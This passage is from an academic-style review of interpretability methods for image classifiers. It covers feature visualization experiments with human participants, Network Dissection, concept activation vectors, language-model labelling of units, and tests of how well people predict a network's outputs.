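Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the forced-choice test and included real photographs as a simple baseline for comparison with the synthetic images. Participants scored 82% with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no examples. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using units that the method's inventors had picked as easy to interpret.

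Photographs also led by 73% to 65% when participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not choose by elimination. Elimination could explain some of the lead when weakly activating examples were shown, because it is easier when those examples are photographs too. Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network they tested in 2023. Synthetic images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those for the ordinary version, but much less than photographs.

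The forced-choice test does not really address the argument about causes, because a participant who thinks a unit responds to faces will usually pick the right photograph even if the unit actually responds to eyes.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), designed a test in which that mistake should matter. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with part of the image covered by a 90-pixel-wide square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated it more.

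The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them only one type of reference image: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

People scored 68% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points. The control group scored 60%, probably because people can often guess that covering the main object will matter more than covering the background. Assuming that on each trial participants either learned the answer from the synthetic images or did as well as the control group, they learned it from the images in only about one trial in five, since (68 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.2. The two lead researchers, who took the test as experts, scored 68% to 73% with the various images and 62% without.

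Synthetic images helped, but there is no sign of the special advantage that the argument about causes predicts. The test may have been too coarse to detect a small advantage. A 90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a photograph 224 pixels wide, and a square that hides a dog's eye will often hide much of its face.

### Comparing the network's response to both kinds of image

One possible reason synthetic images don't help more is that the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a way to check this without participants. They argue that if an image shows what makes the network recognise a cat, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do.

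They applied the check to the last layer of InceptionV1, where every unit stands for a known category. For each earlier layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between all the layer's activations for one image and those for another. This measure compares only how the values rank within each list, so the activations (1, 4, 9) and (2, 5, 30) have a correlation of 1.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, so they set two reference levels. The upper one, $s_{\text{same}}$, is the average similarity between photographs of the same category. The lower one, $s_{\text{diff}}$, is the average similarity between photographs of different categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. If $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the similarity between a category's synthetic images and its photographs, the score is

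$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the network treats the synthetic image like another photograph of the category, and 0 means the network treats it like a photograph of something else. With made-up values of 0.40 and 0.30 for the reference levels and 0.31 for the synthetic images, the score would be 0.1.

Comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers sampled pairs from ten random categories, with ten synthetic images for each. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for a cat photograph were about as similar to those for a synthetic cat as to those for a pizza or an aeroplane. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

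The mismatch between synthetic images and photographs continued into middle layers, well past the point where differences in edges and colours could explain it. Differences in edges and colours alone would not matter much.

An ordinary change of subject matter is not enough to explain why the synthetic images fail. Geirhos and colleagues computed new reference levels from two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the categories the network had learned. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar category still produced activations much more similar to one another than synthetic images and photographs did.

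It is less clear what the failure means for a viewer. Many visualizations repeat one pattern, such as ears, across the whole image. That alone would make a layer's activations differ from those for a photograph of one dog, even if the unit responds to exactly ears. The score is also sensitive where the two reference levels are close, and the researchers left out a few layers where the levels differed by less than 0.01. They tested only the output units of one network. The check does show that most of this network lacks the resemblance that would justify reading a synthetic image as a stand-in for photographs.

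Passing the test would not establish what a unit responds to either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass, the visualization will pass, and the viewer will still be wrong about what the unit responds to.

### Why the maximum says little about the rest

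Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a better optimiser would not solve the problem, because a viewer can infer very little about a function's other values from its maximum. In their theorem, the viewer has to predict the activation for any other image. The result holds even when the program finds the true maximum and minimum, and the viewer sees both images and knows both activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.

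Someone who ignores the images can always guess the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule for using the images can guarantee anything better. For any rule $D$ and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same two images and the same two activations, for which the rule's worst error is at least half the range:

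$$\max_x\,\lvert f'(x)-D(x)\rvert\ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This holds even if the viewer knows that the function is a neural network, is piecewise linear, or never decreases as its inputs increase.

Two units that take a single pixel as input show why. The pixel's brightness $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit's activation is $f(x)=x$. The second unit's activation, $g(x)$, rises slowly to 0.02 at $x=0.98$ and then steeply to 1 at $x=1$. Both activations are lowest, at 0, for a black pixel and highest, at 1, for a white one, so the two units' visualizations are identical.

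At a brightness of 0.9, however, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is about 0.018. The first unit responds to anything bright, while the second responds almost only to pure white. A viewer who has to give one prediction for both units can do no better than about 0.46, which is off by 0.44 for each. Even the easier question of whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum has opposite answers for the two units.

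Knowing more about the function can help. The second unit has a slope of 49 in its final stretch, so a viewer who knew that no slope exceeded 1 could rule it out, leaving only $f$. But the limit has to be tight, because in this example the theorem already applies in full if slopes of 2 are possible. Networks that resist adversarial changes tend to have gentler slopes, which may be one reason synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful.

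The theorem is compatible with the 82% that people scored in the forced-choice test, because it only rules out a guarantee for every possible unit, and the units that training produces may mostly resemble $f$. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained units resemble $f$, but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also found a hint that people do better on simpler units. Among 84 units of InceptionV1, people scored higher on those for which the gradient changed direction less at the start of the climb (rank correlation −0.36). Their scores showed no such relation to a measure of how straight the whole path was.

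The same limit applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since they too show only a few high points of the function. That fits the steep drop in people's scores when the photographs they had to judge came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Real photographs would pass the check on the network's response, but the theorem still applies to them.

### Starting from photographs

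Newer methods try to make the network process the synthetic image more naturally. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalises changes to the activations of an early layer, $f_\ell$:

$$\max_x\; f(x)-\lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x_0)\rVert.$$

A large $\lambda$ leaves the photograph almost unchanged, while $\lambda=0$ allows it to change towards an ordinary visualization. Intermediate values exaggerate details already in the photograph. In one example, the network had misclassified a barber shop as a truck, and the altered image suggested that it had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the truck's side.

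The researchers ran Geirhos and colleagues' check with a different correlation. Ordinary visualizations again did poorly. The altered photographs passed, and on average they were more similar to photographs of the category than those photographs were to each other. Passing is weaker evidence for a method that starts from a photograph, because the unaltered photograph would also pass. The method can also mislead in a new way. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the image changed a great deal, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore recommend showing only the changes in regions that a heatmap marks as important, so the result also depends on the heatmap.

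Accentuated images helped people only a little. In a test with photographs that activated a unit for unusual reasons, participants scored 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with the photographs that activated the unit most strongly and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation, but its 2.5-point lead over photographs is small compared with the standard errors of about 5 points.

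VITAL starts from noise and adjusts the image so that each channel's activations follow the same distribution as they do for reference photographs, 50 per category, rather than maximising the activation. The program sorts both sets of values and pairs them in order, from lowest to highest. Suppose an ear channel has the values 0, 1 and 6 at three positions in a photograph, and 5, 6 and 7 in the synthetic image, which has ears everywhere. The differences are 5, 5 and 1, so the program lowers the first two values and keeps one ear. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights the activations by their relevance to the unit, which it estimates with a heatmap-type method.

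Görgün and colleagues compared their images of ImageNet categories with images from two older methods. They recorded how often ResNet50, the network they were visualizing, assigned an image to the intended category, and how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did so.

| Images | ResNet50, % correct | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, built from waves | 21.3 | 6.7 |
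| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 |

The older methods may be capable of more than this. In the same paper, the images these methods produced activated 90 inner units less strongly on average than the units' top 50 photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues, however, found that visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do.

In a study with 58 participants, people also found VITAL's images easier to understand, rating them higher and describing them more accurately. In a second study, 42 people took a version of the occlusion test on nine inner units and scored 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the standard method. The 2021 participants scored 68% with a similar standard method, so the trials in this second study were probably much easier. It also reports no scores for photographs or for people who saw no images, the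 comparisons that weakened the case for the older method.

VITAL's paper does not report running the check of Geirhos and colleagues. VITAL's images would probably do fairly well on it, since VITAL optimises something close to what the check measures. However, the check compares each channel's values position by position, while VITAL matches them regardless of position. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a related score, the distance between a visualization and a category's photographs in the network's intermediate layers, and cautions that no single score is enough.

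A drawback of using reference photographs is that they partly determine what the viewer sees. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other categories to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the images correctly. The images had become harder to recognise, although the network was the same. In the cow example, all the reference photographs would contain cows, so the image would probably contain them too, whether or not the unit responds to them. The relevance weights are meant to prevent this. With them, the image of a mushroom category showed little more than the cap and its colouring. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that such an image may be closer to what the network uses but harder for people to understand.

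### What to use the images for

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploratory but not confirmatory use. They ask anyone who proposes a new method to run their check, and advise users to combine the images with other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset. Outside auditors have a further reason not to rely on the images, because anyone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

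The method's inventors would agree with much of this. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself, and presented it as one building block among several. Later work in that tradition combines it with other evidence. Gorton, for instance, compared the visualizations of curve detectors with photographs and with artificial curves. The remaining disagreement is about how much synthetic images add to such a combination. In the occlusion test, synthetic images and photographs together did no better than either alone.

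A synthetic image can be useful for exploration even if it is a poor guide to the unit's usual behaviour. *Probing the Probes* visualized directions in a layer that stood for concepts such as "boat" and "horse". The images for directions derived with a classifier showed boats with more water and horses with more grass than the images for directions derived from outlines of the objects. This is a good reason to suspect that the classifier-derived directions had picked up the background, which researchers can test on photographs of boats on land.

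The absence of a pattern is much weaker evidence. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) invited researchers to find triggers that the organisers had hidden in a network, small patterns that made it give a chosen wrong answer. Two entrants, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximising a category's score tended to obscure the trigger, because the image filled with the category's stronger, ordinary features. They got better results by matching the direction of the network's output instead of maximising the score. A viewer who sees no snow in the visualization of "wolf" therefore can't conclude that the classifier ignores snow, since fur and ears may raise the score more.

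## Putting names to features

Viewers of heatmaps and synthetic images have to work out which pattern they are looking at. Concept names are meant to identify it for them. The names may come from a fixed list, the person asking the question, a crowd of volunteers or a language model, and they can only describe what that source has words for.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to label single units using a fixed list of concepts. They assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. Most labels apply to outlined regions, but scene and texture labels cover the whole photograph.

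The program runs the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of a unit's activations exceed. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marks every pixel that reaches the threshold. If $M$ is the marked area and $L$ is the area labelled with some concept, the score is their intersection over union, summed over the photographs:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum\lvert M\cap L\rvert}{\sum\lvert M\cup L\rvert}.$$

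Suppose a unit's marked area is 1,000 pixels, grass covers 5,000, and they overlap in 400. The union is 1,000 + 5,000 − 400 = 5,600 pixels, so the score is 400/5,600 = 0.071. The usual cutoff is 0.04, so the unit counts as a grass detector although 60% of its marked area lies outside the grass. A unit whose 1,000 pixels all lie on grass would fail if the grass covered 30,000 pixels, because it would score only 0.033. The score therefore combines whether the unit responds only to grass with how much of the grass it covers.

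If several concepts pass, the unit gets only the highest-scoring one as its label, which can hide that the unit is polysemantic. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units for which people had already found a valid description.

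| Layer | Units people could describe | Of these, colour or texture units | Program's labels accepted | People's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 96% | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 78% | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44% | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 35% | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 18% | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures are most common in the early layers, and objects, parts and scenes in the late ones. People could describe the largest share of units in the last layer. This is further evidence against the claim that features become unreadable with depth, though it comes from only one old network. The program did worst in the first layer, where Broden's words for colours and textures fitted only a minority of the units.

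Even a reasonable label may be wrong. The program called one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the highlighted patches, but only the second would lead us to expect a response to window blinds. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. For 96 of the 117 units whose label changed, what the unit detected before and after was similar in shape, texture or colour. This suggests that the name "white dogs" was more specific than the feature, though it doesn't prove that the unit had always responded to whiteness, because retraining changes the weights.

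Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are more meaningful than random combinations of units, since earlier work had found that they were not. They rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures that together carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers on both versions and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. A network can therefore be nearly as accurate with far fewer nameable units. The test compared units only with random mixtures, so it doesn't contradict the later finding that people interpret dictionary elements better than units.

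All these results depend on the list of concepts. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden scores poorly even if people find the pattern obvious. Broden also drops distinctions of position, such as "left" and "top", when it merges labels. The InceptionV1 elements that Bozoukov found, which respond to an animal on the left or facing right, could at best be labelled "animal".

### Concept activation vectors

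Network Dissection starts with a unit and looks for a word that describes it. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, reverse that order. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow collects photographs with and without snow and records a layer's activations for both sets. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The vector for "snow" is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary.

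A simpler version subtracts one set's average from the other's. If a layer's two units average (5, 4) with snow and (2, 0) without, the difference is (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this gives the vector $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The companion method, TCAV, then multiplies $v$ by the gradient of a category's score $y$ with respect to the activations $a$:

$$S=\nabla_a\, y\cdot v.$$

If the gradient for "wolf" is (0.5, −0.25), then $S$ = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so a small step in the snow direction raises the wolf score. The TCAV score is the share of test photographs for which $S$ is positive. Because it depends only on the sign of $S$, a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives a score of 100%.

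The weak point is the probe, because a probe for snow may instead use the pale ground and winter light that photographs of snow also tend to contain. *Probing the Probes* tested this on a late layer of ResNet50 with 148 objects from Broden. For each object, the researchers trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to separate 50 photographs that the standard probe had wrongly classified as containing the object from ordinary photographs without it. Although none of its training photographs contained the object, the second probe was right about new photographs 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the standard probe and 50% for guessing.

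High accuracy therefore does not show that a probe has found its concept. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". The paper interprets this as evidence that standard probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first probe was used to select the second one's training photographs. Anything the first probe mistakes for a car lies on the "car" side of its boundary, so a probe trained on those mistakes will tend to point in a similar direction whatever the first one had learned.

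The visual evidence is more direct. The photographs that best matched the standard "car" direction showed street scenes with roads, buildings and vegetation. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly because they show whether there is sky. Probes trained on object outlines had shown less background in their synthetic images, but for "car" they seemed to favour shiny metal, which is not the whole concept either.

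The standard probes had still learned something about their concepts. A step in the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for an irrelevant direction. But several late layers showed no clear effect. People who choose a concept in advance are also prone to confirmation bias. For the wolf classifier, a high TCAV score for "snow" would be weak evidence that it relies on snow rather than pale backgrounds in general, unless the photographs without snow included pale sand and white walls.

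### Rewriting a layer as parts or regions

Some explainers convert a layer into something easier to name. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, trained a second network to turn a middle layer's maps into object parts. It sends the maps through two tracks. In the first, training pushes each filter to respond at a single place on objects of a single category, as a detector for a bird's head would. Patterns that repeat across an object count as texture and go through the second track. The network adds the two outputs,

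$$x=p\,x_{\text{parts}}+(1-p)\,x_{\text{textures}},$$

and uses the sum to reconstruct the original network's later layers.

The new filters stayed at a much steadier distance from landmarks such as the head or tail than the original ones did. The average $p$ was about 0.8 to 0.96 for the VGG networks and 0.58 to 0.71 for AlexNet. Feeding the reconstructed features back into networks that classified six kinds of animal raised the error rate by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points.

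The rewriting may lose more than that small rise suggests. Training rewards a high $p$, so a value of 0.96 doesn't mean that the original network relies on parts for 96% of its decision. If that network recognises dogs by their fur, training pushes the explainer to express as much of this as it can through a filter for the head, which usually appears along with fur. The rest stays in the texture track, which isn't designed to be readable. Training also doesn't name the parts. For birds, the researchers afterwards assigned 58 filters to the head, 167 to the neck and 243 to the torso. They left out ResNets, whose shortcut connections mix features from several layers in one map.

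Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, had people name the features. They took 50 correct predictions by a ten-category VGG-16 network and weighted the feature maps in its last nine convolutional layers as Grad-CAM does. They dropped maps with zero, negative or small weights, grouped the rest by the region they highlighted and merged each group into one picture. In a web game, 210 players saw only the highlighted region, guessed the category and typed what had helped them.

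| Layer | Maps kept | Share of weight kept | Groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the nine | 52.7% | 70.2% | 4.3 |
| Fifth | 44.9% | 72.1% | 4.8 |
| Last | 14.6% | 78.4% | 3.3 |

These figures may understate how much the grouping loses. A channel that responds to the shape of a husky's ear and one that responds to the ear's fur highlight the same place, so they probably end up in one group, which a player would call "ear".

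The game also affected the labels players chose. In a photograph of a church, one group mainly highlighted the sky, but its top label was "steeple", because players trying to guess "church" report whatever helped them guess it. Some players said they didn't know the names of the features they saw. Bianchi and colleagues suggest recruiting experts, but warn that experts' labels could make the network seem more specific than it is.

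In a survey of 165 people, the labelled pictures scored 5.8 out of 7 for informativeness, against 5.0 for Grad-CAM, but were not significantly easier to understand or more trusted. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The labels did provide at least one good lead, that "person" was important for recognising the tench, a fish, presumably because anglers hold it up for the camera. A TCAV test also indicated that "person" was important.

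### Scoring readability without people

The game needed labels for 1,954 pictures to explain 50 predictions, so researchers have looked for programs that can replace the human reader. One task for such a program is to judge whether people could interpret a feature.

Klindt and colleagues had a program take the forced-choice test by picking whichever new photograph looked more like the ones that activated the unit most strongly. In early layers of ResNet50, the program's choices predicted people's fairly well, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In later layers, they predicted people's choices less well.

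The program that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2024 uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements, and the weakly activating examples as well. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and a set of examples $E$, with plus signs for strong activation and minus signs for weak. The program computes

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]-\big[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)\big].$$

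If the strongly activating photograph has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and the weakly activating one has 0.35 and 0.50, the result is (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.50) = 0.45. A positive result means the program would choose correctly. The program converts the result into a probability and averages over 20 trials.

The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and at 0.98 with the averages for whole models. The researchers then tested 236 people on the 42 units the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on random ones, and worse on the hard units.

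This is good evidence that the program can replace people in that particular test, faults included. But the program found no systematic difference between units and two kinds of sparse autoencoder elements, whereas people had read Colin and colleagues' elements better than units. Those elements came from a different algorithm, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the program may be missing something that people see.

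The program's scores, averaged over 835 models, showed variation with depth in more detail than human tests had. Scores for convolutional and linear layers started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. The first dip comes earlier than the middle-layer dip that people's ratings of transformers suggested. In a ResNet-50 that the researchers followed through training, scores peaked after the first of 100 passes through the data and then fell as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns colours and simple shapes, which are easy to read, and later replaces them. Training a network to maximise the score could therefore keep its features crude.

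Automated measures sometimes disagree. GoogLeNet ranked as the most readable of the 835 models on a measure of how alike the images that activate a unit most strongly look, but Zhou and colleagues had placed it fourth of five architectures by the number of distinct concepts its units detect. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tend to be less interpretable, the reverse of the trend across the 835 models.

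The same paper reports that its computed measures often outperformed the participants in its user studies, and concludes that such measures can be more reliable than people. That may be true for finding out what a set of images has in common. But if a program detects a common pattern that people miss, the feature is readable only to the program, so a measure of human readability should reproduce people's failures too.

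### Labels written by language models

The second job is to name the feature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), automated interpretability is based on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. If so, a language model that can process images should be able to do that analysis instead.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain predictions by VGG16. For each prediction, a separate method identified the five most relevant channels, then produced a heatmap for each and selected the photographs that best represented it. GPT-4o named what each channel's photographs had in common, then explained how that pattern related to the highlighted part of the original image.

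The researchers asked 21 volunteers to judge the results for eight images. In 78% of responses, the volunteers agreed that the label described a common pattern in the representative photographs. They agreed that it identified the highlighted areas of the original image in only 61% of responses, and disagreed in 26%. Agreement on the highlighted areas was 85% for the most relevant channel, but between 52% and 58% for the other four. A label can therefore fit a channel's representative photographs but fit poorly in the image it is supposed to explain. Similarly, people who could interpret the photographs that activated a unit most strongly often failed on those that activated it less strongly.

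GPT-4o labelled one channel as wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel, but in a photograph of a cheeseburger the channel highlighted French fries. The system's explanation for the mismatch was that fries resemble sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. This may be right, but GPT-4o supplied the link between fries and burgers from its own general knowledge, and the procedure doesn't check whether VGG16 uses that link.

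The instructions also tell GPT-4o to treat sand as the recognised concept when a channel labelled "sand" is active in a photograph of a camel on grass, because camels and sand often occur together. But the channel would also be active if the label were wrong and it detected camels, so the rule counts evidence against the label as support for it. Volunteers who accepted the label, the location and the account of the pattern's presence called the explanation useful 92% of the time, but they were comparing text with pictures, not with the network's behaviour.

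Newer systems try to tie labels more closely to features. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrasting examples help models write better labels for channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision-language model an empty image, switches on one dictionary element inside its image encoder and prompts it to describe the image. The empty image has no surrounding objects or scenery, such as the grass under a horse, that could mislead the model. Explanations improved when the model was also given the photographs that activated the element most. The method needs a language model already attached to the network, which an ordinary image classifier lacks.

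*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines language-model labels with heatmaps. GPT-4o lists attributes that should distinguish a category, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. The method builds a concept vector from the segments for each attribute, then produces a heatmap that shows where the concept appears and how much it contributes to the prediction. In a user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching explanation from five. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% with two older methods and 20% for guessing.

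These heatmaps address both the "where" and the "what", but only for attributes that GPT-4o lists. The method also filters concepts by how well they cover the object itself. Snow hardly overlaps with a husky, so the filter would probably remove it even if GPT-4o had listed it. Elisha and colleagues say that grounding concepts in this way may keep background artefacts out of explanations, which they present as an advantage. But if the classifier relies on the background, its owner needs to know that. They do warn that the explanations could inherit social biases from the language model.

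### Whether a fluent label removes the human limit

Automation removes one limit, human labour, because a program can label every unit in a network. Its judgements can also resemble people's. In a pilot from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models described and rated synthetic images of 100 dictionary elements without knowing which method had made each image. Both AI models and the human group rated the same method highest.

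The other limit is that some features match nothing people can name, and a fluent label for such a feature is more likely to hide the problem than to solve it. Network Dissection leaves a unit unnamed if no concept passes the cutoff, and people who describe a feature can report low confidence. *LINE* (2026), a labelling system that uses a language model, defines the task as assigning a human-interpretable description to every unit. Because no unit can be left blank, polysemantic units and units that respond to patterns invisible to people also get labels, which read as well as the others.

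The invented element responds to a fine grain found only on fur. A language model shown the photographs that activate it most strongly will most likely label it "fur", as a person would. In principle, the model could give a more accurate label, such as "a faint grid with a spacing of three pixels", because words can describe a pattern that nobody sees. But models learn to describe images largely from text that people wrote about what they could see, so little in their training would lead them to such a label. Even if a model did produce one, a person reading it could not tell by looking at a photograph whether the pattern was there.

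Descriptions lose some information even when suitable words exist. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used language models to describe neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Short descriptions captured what most of the neurons responded to, though in an early visual area the images that suppressed a neuron were harder to describe than those that excited it. Putting the pattern into words weakened its match with neural activity, and generating images from the words restored the match.

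Lad and colleagues also test each description by generating images from it and checking, in a computer model of the neuron, whether those images produce the predicted response. Researchers could run the same test on a unit in a convolutional network, using the network itself instead of a model. The test would reveal that a label like "fur" was wrong if the generated fur lacked the grain the unit responds to, but it wouldn't reveal that "snow" was wrong for a unit that responds to anything pale and smooth, since generated snow is both.

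## How people read explanations, and where they go wrong

People interpret heatmaps, synthetic images and labels to form beliefs about the network, and those beliefs can be wrong even when every earlier step has worked. Researchers can test readers much as they test explainers, by checking whether the readers' beliefs are true of the network. The readability tests did this for single features, and other experiments do it for a network's decisions.

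### Predicting the network's output

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output on new images. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) presents a vision transformer that explains its predictions by parts. The paper counts a reader's answer as correct if it matches the class the model chose, even when the model was wrong. A reader who identifies a bird correctly is therefore marked wrong if the model misidentified it.

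Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used simulatability to score explainers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five photographs with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap for each. The person then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs, and went through this cycle three times. The test photographs came without heatmaps, because people could work out the answer from a heatmap without having learned anything about the network.

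Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ be the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ that of a person who has studied the same images without them. The utility of the explainer is the ratio of their chances of being right:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}.$$

After the first five photographs in one task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen no maps, a ratio of 1.39. The final score combines the three sessions. To check whether any colourful overlay would help by making people pay more attention, one group saw maps from an algorithm that marks visually striking regions without using the network.

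| Maps shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky task used a network that, like the original wolf classifier, relied on the background. The network was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the network's answer. The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The fox task used a standard ResNet50 and two ImageNet categories that it often confuses, kit fox and red fox. This network was also wrong on half of the photographs.

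Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements on huskies, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on leaves. None of the six explainers helped on foxes. Each group had about 30 people, so the ranking of the explainers is uncertain. The plain gradient tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves.

The ratios also make the leaf results look worse than they were. People without maps already predicted about 75% of the leaf answers, so even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of only 1.33. Grad-CAM cut people's errors by about 30% on leaves and by a little over half on huskies, a smaller contrast than the ratios of 1.10 for leaves and 1.34 for huskies suggest.

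Colin and colleagues conclude from the uninformative maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is thin, since the scores were slightly below 1 in two tasks and slightly above 1 in the third. But the scores do show that the gains on huskies came from what the maps contained.

### Why the maps failed on foxes

Colin and colleagues used the usual pixel-removal test to check whether the fox maps were less faithful. Faithfulness did not explain the failure on foxes, and in the other two tasks some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The researchers also measured the maps' complexity by how well the maps compressed as image files. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies, but the fox maps were not unusually complex.

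However, the more alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, the less the maps helped. The researchers cut out these regions and used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare them. The fox regions were very alike for every method. As with the husky's ear, a map that marks both foxes' ears doesn't show which property of the ears matters. Snow and grass are much easier to tell apart once a map has highlighted the background.

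This is plausible, but the correlation rests on three tasks that also differ in their networks, difficulty and the reasons for the network's errors. *CRAFT* (2022) tests this more directly. Its factorisation method, which produced the dictionary elements that people read better than units, shows groups of image crops that share a pattern and maps where each pattern occurs, so it supplies some of the missing "what". In the same experiment, it scored 1.53 on huskies and 1.15 on leaves, higher than any heatmap. On foxes it scored 0.87.

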